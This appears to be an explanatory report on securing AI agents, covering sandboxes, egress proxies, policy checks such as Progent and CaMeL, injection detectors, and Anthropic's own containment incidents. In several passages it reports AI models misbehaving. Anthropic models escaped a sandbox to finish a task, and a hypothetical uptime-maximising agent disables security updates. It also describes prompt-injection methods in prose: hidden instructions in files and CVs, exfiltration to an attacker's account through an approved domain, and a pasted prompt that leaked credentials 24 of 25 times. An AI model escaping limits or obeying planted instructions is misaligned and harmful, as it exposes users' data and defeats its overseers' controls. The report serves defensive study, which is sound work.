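# Input detection, behaviour monitoring and build attestation as complements to AI agent sandboxes and permissions

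## AI agents, their boundaries and the three added kinds of tooling

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and takes actions through software tools. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a similar working description: a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. Some agents browse the web, some handle email, and some write software. A successful attack on an agent can result in a deleted file, a leaked record or a payment, whereas one on a chatbot results in bad text.

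Organisations that run agents therefore confine them, mostly through boundary enforcement. This means controls outside the model that limit what an agent can reach or do, whatever the model outputs. Developers and security teams also add three other kinds of tooling: detectors for hostile instructions in what an agent reads, monitors for harmful or abnormal actions, and signed evidence of how a piece of software was built.

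### One task, turn by turn

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which runs in a developer's command-line terminal. Anthropic's documentation gives an example in which a developer asks it to fix some failing tests. The model first requests a command that runs the tests, and three fail. It then requests the contents of the faulty file and its test file. Next it requests an edit and a second test run, and all three tests pass. The model writes a short closing message with no further requests, and the job ends after four turns.

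The model only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are requests to run a command, read a file, fetch a page or use a service. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out each request and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces the next step. The context also contains the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, and the earlier requests and their results. The trace is the ordered record of tool calls with their inputs and results.

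Security controls can be applied in this loop before a call runs, when the harness can still refuse it. If it does, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. Controls can also be applied when a result comes back, which is when text from a stranger's file enters the model's context alongside the developer's own instructions.

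Without any limits, the agent has the same access as the developer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal.

### What each boundary decides

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network an agent's code can use. The lightest kind uses operating system features to restrict individual commands. A container encloses the whole agent, and a virtual machine also gives it a separate kernel, the core of an operating system. Anthropic rates the virtual machine as the strongest separation. Anthropic's own built-in sandbox is the lightest kind. It covers shell commands, but the agent's file-editing tools and add-on servers still run directly on the developer's computer.

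File permissions determine what the agent may read and what it may change, and the two can differ widely. Anthropic describes default settings for its sandbox that let a command read almost the entire computer but write only inside the project folder. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program the command starts.

Egress control restricts where data may go. In Claude Code's sandbox, all network traffic passes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested domain against a list of approved ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that file limits and network limits only work together, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the machine to regain network access.

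Scoped credentials limit what an agent can do with the accounts it uses. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the token that gives access to the developer's code repository, while the agent holds a weaker credential. The proxy checks that credential and the request (for instance, that new code is going only to the agreed branch), then attaches the real token. Hostile code that took over the sandbox could not steal the real token from it.

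The last primitive is a policy check on each tool call. It decides whether a call runs at all, whereas a sandbox limits what the call can touch once it is running. The idea is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with users who had legitimate access to a shared computer and might write hostile programs on it. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It had to meet three requirements:

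- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson compared a commercial operating system of the day with this list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this restriction whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to verify.

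In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities apply the same reasoning to agents. They treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and put the monitor at the points where the agent's requests take effect. The monitor may be split across several places, such as an egress proxy and a tool gateway, provided that together they observe every security-relevant action before it happens. The researchers also apply the principle of least privilege, giving each component only the permissions its task needs.

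That principle is harder to follow for an agent than for a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task may change halfway through. The researchers concede that a monitor can enforce a policy perfectly even when the policy fails to capture what the user wanted, and they leave the problem open.

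Boundaries also reduce how often an agent has to interrupt its user. Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. With a sandbox, the agent can work inside the boundary without asking and needs approval only to go beyond it. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut permission prompts by 84%. The drop is good evidence that a fixed boundary can replace reviews that tired users were doing badly, but it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

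### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Prompt injection means planting instructions in an agent's input to divert it from its task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may act on that line as though the recruiter had written it. This is indirect injection, in which an attacker without access to the system writes something that the system will later read. In direct injection, the hostile text arrives in the user's own message.

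The post's title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form that expects a name or a search term, and the website pastes them into a query. Web developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before the user's text goes in, so the database cannot read that text as a command.

No equivalent exists for language models. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) trace the difference to grammar in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. SQL's grammar lets a program tell the code in a query from the data, but ordinary language has no grammar that separates an order from a quotation of an order, and developers train models to follow instructions. According to David C, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a sequence of tokens,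 with no internal distinction between "data" and "instructions". Developers can mark a passage as untrusted, or train a model to give such passages less weight, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. A typical model converts all text, whether a developer's rule or a stranger's web page, into vectors in one shared space. The paper proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in such models if nothing in their architecture enforces a separation between control and data. It compares them to ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory and so suffered for decades from attacks that made data run as code.

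The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, which depends heavily on the model and the attacker's persistence. On one prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic reports a success rate against its Claude Opus 4.7 model of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% for an attacker who makes a hundred attempts, adapting them along the way.

A "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its powers on their behalf. Security engineers can usually fix such a program. David C regards a language model as inherently confusable, so designers can only make attacks less likely and limit their effects, mainly through safeguards that do not depend on a language model. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

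### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of AI agents by whether they start with an external attacker, a user or the model. Prompt injection, the best-known danger, comes from external attackers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national agencies, gives examples of all three kinds of risk.

A hostile outsider attacks through the things an agent reads or uses. In the guidance's example, the outsider sends a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

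A user can do harm carelessly or deliberately. In the guidance's example, an agent that installs software patches has permission to write anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, removing a record that investigators might have needed.

In the remaining case, the model exceeds its instructions although nobody intends harm. An agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. Anthropic has seen its own models escape from a sandbox to complete a task. The company adds that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

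A boundary works the same way whatever the source of the harm. If a password never enters the sandbox, no attacker, insider or overeager model can send it out. But a boundary can't distinguish actions by their purpose. The agent that deleted the logs had permission to write to them, and the deletion was harmful because of the reason for it. Detectors and monitors are meant to judge such reasons, and how well they work depends heavily on the source of the harm. A program that searches incoming documents for planted instructions has nothing to find when the insider types the request or the model arrives at the idea unprompted.

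### Three questions for the added tooling

Input detection, the first of the three added kinds of tooling, checks whether an input is hostile. A detector examines a web page, a file or a tool's result for prompt injection before or while the agent reads it.

Behaviour monitoring checks whether the agent is doing something wrong. An action gate checks one proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. Anomaly detection examines more of the trace and flags departures from a model of normal behaviour. Either could in principle catch the deleted logs or the disabled updates, cases where no outsider planted anything.

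Build attestation helps users check whether a piece of software came from its stated source. An attestation is a signed statement about software, for example about how someone built it. The underlying record of source code, build system and inputs is the software's provenance, and the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification sets levels for how far others can trust that record. These checks are relevant to both the code libraries that a coding agent installs and the agent's own extensions. Such extensions include MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, and skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task.

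An extension needs more than one of these checks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can run hostile code and also feed hostile text into the model's context. Anthropic notes that traditional software precautions, such as fixing the version and verifying the signature, cover only the code. A connector that passes all of those precautions can still fetch a document containing hidden instructions.

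The tools also differ in how they fail. Sandboxes, file limits and egress rules are deterministic, so the same request gets the same answer whatever the model has read. Signature checks are also deterministic, but they establish only who signed what. Input detectors and many behaviour monitors make probabilistic estimates, which are sometimes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum wants both kinds of tool. It argues that deterministic limits alone may not strike the right balance between safety and usefulness, and that detection is too immature to rely on alone.

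A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of hostile inputs it lets through. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 harmless documents and 10 that contain planted instructions. If the detector flags 20 of the harmless documents, its false positive rate is 2%. If it lets 1 of the hostile documents through, its false negative rate is 10%.

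Of the 29 alarms, 20 are false, even though both numbers sound respectable. Hostile documents are rare in most settings, so even a low false positive rate can overwhelm the people who answer the alarms, and they may start approving things by reflex, as Claude Code's users did. The miss rate also matters because an attacker can send more than one document. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of going undetected, an attacker who sent ten could expect one to get through.

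### What six national agencies ask for

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is still current, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security last modified its web version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in September.

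The agencies' guidance begins by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Some organisations already go well beyond that. Anthropic writes that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. As an AI developer, Anthropic is not a typical employer, but its safeguards have to protect much riskier work than the agencies endorse.

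The agencies tell organisations not to rely on any single mechanism and to place controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. They recommend filtering inputs for prompt injection, but say these controls only partially mitigate the common risks. For deployment, they recommend widening access in phases, listing forbidden actions, and having a second agent check new tasks against policy before anything runs. They also say high-risk agents should work in separate domains and agents in general should have no write access to logs. Denying write access would have stopped the insider's request outright. As a backup during day-to-day operation, the agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

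The agencies advise operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, and to use rules or a baseline of normal behaviour to trigger an alert or a pause. They also recommend looking for gaps between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and running several independent monitors that check the agent's reports against the system's logs. They acknowledge that monitoring is difficult because agents can act faster than people can follow, their logs are long and repetitive, and an attacker who works through a trusted agent leaves records that look legitimate.

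The agencies advise organisations to confirm that each third-party component comes from a trusted source, keep a registry of accepted components, and restrict agents to approved versions of approved tools. They recommend that organisations buying agent software consult CISA's guidance on the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. The agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code, which is separate from proving how that code was built. The agencies' guidance gives build provenance much less space, mentioning SLSA once, in an appendix, as one framework that developers might consult.

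All three kinds of added tooling have official backing, but the agencies give no error rates for any of them. Such figures would be hard to trust because, according to the agencies, existing tests of agent security can give different results after minor changes in meaning, vary from one scenario to the next and only partly reflect real deployments, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until the tests improve, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo actions over efficiency.

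## What a working boundary still lets through

Boundaries enforced outside the model stop most of the prompt injection attacks that succeed against an undefended agent. Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent with tools for email, workplace chat, banking and travel booking. Testers add indirect injections to its 97 ordinary user tasks and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. They also count how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for security.

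Progent and CaMeL are two of the most widely tested systems. Both check tool calls against a policy, as Anderson's reference monitor would, and ordinary code makes the final decision.

### How Progent checks a call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy made of rules about tools and their arguments. Arguments are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient of a message. Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

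In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first the policy allows only one search, for that email's sender and subject. The task on the list is to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes a wider policy that adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary.

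The model that rewrites the policy is an obvious target because it reads the same untrusted emails as the agent. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if the old one already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. A policy that allows any additional call needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance, so an attacker who fools the model into requesting more permissions cannot obtain them without it.

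With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the number of tasks completed. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user in this test by having the approver accept every request, so the result doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. When a person reviewed the first policy and each later expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, which suggests that reviewing them would be much less tiring than approving individual commands.

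On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues believe even a person would struggle to identify these tools without knowing beforehand which ones to trust.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) fixes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the system, explains that CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and how data should pass between them. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts particular facts from it. An interpreter, ordinary software rather than a model, runs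 the program and makes the tool calls.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The program reads the file, has the quarantined model extract the amount and the payee, and makes the payment. If someone has added a line to the file telling the agent to email the user's records to a stranger, the agent doesn't send the email, because the program has no email step and the quarantined model cannot add one.

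The added line could still change the payee. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it, and a policy checks these labels when the program calls a tool. The policy can stop a payment whose recipient came from an untrusted file, and the user can then approve it.

Narisetty and colleagues summarise the CaMeL developers' published results. Under attack, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and CaMeL stopped every attack of the kind it is designed to stop. The model also had to process and produce almost three times as much text.

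### What later tests found

Both sets of results come from a fixed collection of attacks, so they are weak evidence of how a defence performs against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent against such an attacker. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the policies. They took eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo and ran the study three times.

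Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The team then wrote an attack by hand on the policy-writing model, presenting the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step. This attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, less often than the standard attack.

Narisetty and colleagues call this one small data point. The model is weak and the sample is narrow. In one of the benchmark's three parts, no attack succeeded even against the undefended agent, so that part provides no evidence about Progent. The team tried only one adaptive template. Its gentler wording, meant to fool the policy writer, probably also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They did not try an attack confined to tools that the policy already allowed, or one optimised automatically using the model's internals. In this test, Progent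 also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Two larger studies support the claim that these boundaries are strong. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote each attack over six rounds, with the number of successes as its only feedback. Across five models, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 7.7% of cases against Progent and 0% to 1.8% against CaMeL. The same method raised attack success against one input detector from zero to 28.0% on one of the models.

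*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested each defence on 13,935 attacked cases across 15 open models, most of them small. CaMeL let through 20 attacks. Progent let through 676, or 4.9%, compared with 16.7% for the undefended agents, and at least one attack succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Progent's code enforced its policies correctly, but the agent's own model had written those policies, and they allowed some harmful calls and blocked some calls that the user's task needed.

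Wrong or rigid policies also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. The table below shows the share of user tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them. The last row comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks that are more open-ended and cover shopping, software projects and daily life.

| Test | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
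|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini (Ma and colleagues) | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-Flash (Ma and colleagues) | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| AgentDojo, average of 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 59.4% | 43.8% | 24.9% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0% |

CaMeL's losses here are far larger than the seven points its developers reported, partly because many of these models are bad at writing the programs CaMeL needs. With one small model, Xu and colleagues found that 68% of the final programs would not run.

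CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn has a different cause. Every task in that benchmark requires the agent to change its plan after reading something, for example when a checkout page requires it to log in first. CaMeL fixes its plan before reading anything, so it completed none of the tasks with any model. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so the older benchmark hardly shows the problem. Progent can revise its policy as it goes, but Li and colleagues found that its mistakes accumulated over long tasks with many tools, until it was blocking almost everything useful.

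*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will fail fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems likely where the failure comes from a program that doesn't run, but less likely for tasks like AgentDyn's, since even an excellent planner can't account for an instruction it hasn't seen.

Some tasks require untrusted text to influence what the agent does. An agent that fixes software bugs has to learn what is in the bug report, and on a public project anyone can write one. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which an isolated model reads the report and passes on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. The agent that writes the fix might receive a file number, a range of lines and a category of bug, none of which can carry an instruction.

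In their test, attack success fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. Shopping and calendar agents built on the same principle had no such loss. An attacker can still supply false information in all three designs. For example, a misleading bug report may send the agent to the wrong file even if the report contains no instructions.

Other defences also exclude some attacks. Shi and colleagues do not try to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For instance, a seller can manipulate a shopping agent into preferring one product over other suitable ones without causing a forbidden tool call. Xu and colleagues propose a stricter defence, CapLite, which requires every recipient, amount and destination to be stated in the user's request or confirmed by the user. No attack succeeded in their 13,935 cases. But CapLite doesn't restrict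 the text of a message, so false or harmful wording can still reach a recipient the user named.

All these systems also assume that the user's request is trustworthy. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if someone tricks a user into pasting a stranger's text, the labels that separate trusted from untrusted content are wrong from the start. Anthropic's staff have shown how easily this can happen.

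### Three failures at Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of how it contains its own agents, including several risks it had missed. Three of those risks show what a boundary can fail to catch in a real product.

#### Data sent through an approved domain

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can access the folder the user has chosen, but not the user's other files. Its list of approved domains has to include Anthropic's own, because the product needs to call Anthropic's servers to work.

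An outside party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude leak other files there. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account.

The egress proxy let the traffic through because the destination domain was on its allowlist, but it did not check whose account would receive the files. Anthropic's servers could not have caught this, because they cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other program that uses the service. Anthropic therefore put another proxy inside the virtual machine, where it can identify the machine's own requests. This proxy forwards requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key now fails.

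Anthropic had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, but now suggests thinking of it as a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the agent access to every function reachable there. A company that approves a file-sharing site for its agent to download documents has also approved uploads to any account on that site, unless something checks the request itself. The proxy for Claude Code's cloud version checks more narrowly, examining both the destination and the repository branch the new code is going to.

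This kind of leak is also hard to find afterwards, because the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

#### An employee who pasted a stranger's prompt

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran a controlled exercise to see whether an attacker could reach Claude Code through its user. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request for help from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step asked the agent to read the employee's stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When the team repeated it 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

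According to Anthropic, the data left through a permitted path. A boundary can check whether the agent may read a file and contact an address, but not who wrote the text that the user pasted. The model's own defences did not help either, because they rely on what the user appears to want, and here the request came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

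The account doesn't describe any change to Claude Code after this exercise. It names two limits that would have worked: egress control that blocks the outgoing request whatever its purpose, and file permissions that keep the agent from reading the credentials. The file permissions matter because the default sandbox allows broad read access. The account doesn't specify which sandbox settings the employee used, so the 24 successes are better evidence of how readily the model complied than of how well the sandbox performs.

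The team later shared the working prompt in the company's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The team then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

#### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

When a developer opens a new project folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the developer had answered.

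In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review a proposed change, and an attacker has defined a hook in the project's settings file. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, so the attacker's command ran before the developer saw the prompt asking whether to trust the project.

The trust question governed only what happened after the user answered, so the user could not refuse something that had already run. In Anderson's terms, the check was not always invoked. Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs anything in a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's computer.

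### Four kinds of gap

These results and incidents point to four kinds of gap, which call for different tools.

- An agent can do harm using only permitted actions. The phishing exercise is an example, as are the misleading bug report and the manipulated shopping agent. Input detectors and behaviour monitors each address part of this gap.

- The policy itself can be wrong. Cowork's egress rule approved a whole domain when the product needed only certain requests to it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. The tests on small models show that language models make them too. A monitor that judges actions separately from the policy might catch a harmful call that the policy wrongly allows.

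- The boundary software can have a flaw, as with the trust question in Claude Code. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that researchers had found a weakness in a widely used commercial sandbox that could let an agent leak data despite its network limits. At Anthropic, the well-established isolation software held up, and the failures were in newer code that the company had written around it. Monitoring can provide a second chance to notice such a failure, but isolation can get in the way, since a company's endpoint security software cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine.

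- Users and administrators can admit hostile code because they trust it. Cowork now runs local MCP servers outside its virtual machine, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer, and Anthropic treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install. The virtual machine gives no protection against a malicious one. Build attestation is the added tool most relevant here. A remote MCP server is harder to check, because its operator can change what it does at any time after the user has approved it.

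## Detecting hostile instructions in what an agent reads

Input detectors check text for prompt injection before an agent acts on it. They are useful mainly where a sandbox or permission system has to allow an action. In the Claude Cowork leak, for example, a detector might have flagged the instructions in the user's file before the model read them.

### From a tool result to a flag

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a charting library to a project. The agent fetches the library's README, its introductory file, and someone has planted an instruction in it. A detector has to intercept the file, divide it into passages, score each passage and compare the scores with a threshold. The operator has to decide what happens to flagged passages.

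Interception depends on where text enters the agent's context. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, sorts an agent's inputs by how far developers trust them. Developers generally trust the user's request and the system prompt, which holds their own standing instructions. They distrust tool results because they don't control the web pages and files that the results come from. Stored reference documents fall in between, because most of the papers treat them as safe but some attacks start there. The README arrives as a tool result. Anthropic says that tool calls in Claude Code and Claude Cowork pass through proxies that can inspect the returned text before it enters the model's context.

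The detector has to examine the text the model will receive, which may differ from what a person sees on screen. In 27 of the 37 attack papers Wang and colleagues reviewed, the attackers made the planted text hard to notice, for example by encoding it, putting it in an image or burying it in a long document. A detector that checked only the visible page would miss some of this text.

Small detection models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software cuts a long file into passages and checks each one. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless passages and a file has 40 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. The false-alarm rate per passage can therefore look much better than the rate per file, which is the one users notice.

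The detector scores each passage and flags those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. The threshold can also vary with the source. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a component of prompt-shield, Munirathinam's own open-source detector, that keeps a running record of suspicious inputs from each source. In one test, ten inputs that scored below the threshold led the detector to block a later input from the same source that it would otherwise have let through.

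The safest response to a flag is to drop the README, but then the agent can't learn how to install the library. Removing only the planted text keeps the rest, but the detector has to find where that text begins and ends. The software can also leave everything in place and add a warning for the agent, which takes little effort but works only if the model heeds it. It can also ask a person to decide, but that is slower, and the person may stop reading the alarms if there are too many. The false positive rate limits which responses are practical. If the detector wrongly flags one document in twenty, an operator could add needless warnings to those documents without much harm but could hardly discard them all.

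### Why Anthropic scans before the model reads

Reviewers could also search the logs for planted instructions afterwards. Anthropic prefers to scan live because the log may show only an authorised call, as in the Cowork leak.

This argument is strongest for ordinary service logs, which record little beyond the call. An organisation that kept the full trace, including the text of every tool result, could still search it for the planted instruction, but the data would already be gone.

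Anthropic wants the results of any tool that uses the network to be scanned in the same way as web pages, even when the company trusts the tool itself. The agent has to wait for each scan, but Anthropic accepts this delay and notes that the classifier can be a small, fast model, separate from the one that does the agent's reasoning.

Agents increasingly keep notes, project instructions and working files between sessions. These need to be scanned again later, because an instruction planted in any of them will load every time the agent starts. Anthropic therefore expects classifiers that run at the start of a session to become more common. It also warns about systems in which one agent delegates reading to another. If the main agent trusts its helper's summary more than it would trust the original page, it will also place more trust in any planted instruction that the summary repeats.

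### How detectors score a passage

Pattern rules require the least computation of any detector design. A developer writes a list of regular expressions, which are templates that match many variations of a phrase, and the detector searches each passage for matches. The search takes almost no time, and anyone can see which rule caused a flag. But a reworded version of a known attack may not match any rule.

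Munirathinam ran prompt-shield's rules, without its other detectors, on 8,276 attack prompts from three academic collections. These prompts were not used to design the rules. The rules caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in the three collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 99% of those that asked it to send data out. They caught only 35–45% of attacks whose planted instructions used none of the usual override wording. Such instructions would also be the easiest to blend into a README.

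Small classifiers learn to detect hostile instructions from labelled examples of hostile and harmless text. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Both versions are far smaller than the models that run agents, so they can check every tool result with little computation. Classifiers recognise many paraphrases that rules miss, but their accuracy depends heavily on how closely new text resembles the training examples. PromptSentinel-X, a classifier that Munirathinam discusses, had an accuracy of 98.49% and a false positive rate of 0.5% on 465 test examples. Those examples came from the same collection as its training data, and Munirathinam warns against expecting similar results on unfamiliar text.

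A second language model can act as a judge. SelfDefend, for example, uses a shadow model solely to classify what the main model receives. A capable judge that also sees the user's request can consider whether an instruction fits the task, which a list of phrases cannot do. The extra model requires more computing power and adds delay, and Wang and colleagues consider its explanations unreliable. Narisetty and colleagues also cite guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, that a model screening for injections is itself open to injection.

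A known-answer test checks whether a suspicious passage diverts a model from a simple task with a known answer, such as repeating a random code. The detector gives the model the task and the passage in the same input. If the model doesn't return the code, the passage has probably diverted it. The test doesn't need a list of typical attack phrases, but it requires an extra model call for each passage. It also shows only how one model behaved on one artificial task. A planted instruction might have no effect in the test but still work on the agent, and a harmless but confusing passage might make a weak test model fail.

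Other detectors use signals from inside the agent's model. A language model computes attention weights, numbers that determine how strongly each word draws on the words before it. According to Wang and colleagues, an injection can shift these weights away from the developer's instructions and towards the planted text. The detector Attention Tracker looks for signs of this shift. Collecting the signal takes little extra computation because the model already produces the weights, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read them and has to depend on the provider.

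The detector Attention Tracker reached an AUC of 1.00 on standard benchmarks. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hostile input above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.00 means that every hostile input scored higher than every harmless one. Narisetty and colleagues report that it missed 69% of another set of attacks, and that a simple adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100%. AUC can hide this kind of failure because it measures only the ranking, whereas a detector in use must apply a fixed threshold to text that its developers have never seen.

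### Harmless text that looks hostile

A security analyst might ask an agent to summarise a report on prompt injection. The report would be full of the phrases that detectors look for, so a crude detector would flag it. The NotInject test set measures this problem with 339 harmless queries that contain words typical of attacks.

Munirathinam found that prompt-shield's rules flagged 0.9% of these queries. Adding a detector for reworded versions of known attacks raised the figure to 3.8%, or ten more false alarms. On a separate public test set, the same addition raised the F1 score from 0.033 to 0.378. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rules alone were almost useless on that set, so the extra false alarms may have been worth accepting. Whether they would be in practice depends on how often the agent's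 users write about security.

Some harmless text is hard to classify because it contains instructions. The README in the earlier example includes steps for installing the library, and the developer wants the agent to follow them. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, meaning that the user has authorised the agent to decide what to do partly from what it finds, for instance in a configuration file. They argue that most benchmarks leave these tasks out, which makes defences that ignore or reject outside text look better than they are.

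A detector that finds an instruction in a tool result still has to estimate whether the user would want the agent to follow it. A small classifier that receives one passage at a time, without the user's request, lacks much of the information it needs to do this. A false positive rate measured on ordinary documents may therefore underestimate the rate for a coding agent, which regularly reads legitimate instructions in installation guides and configuration files.

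### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

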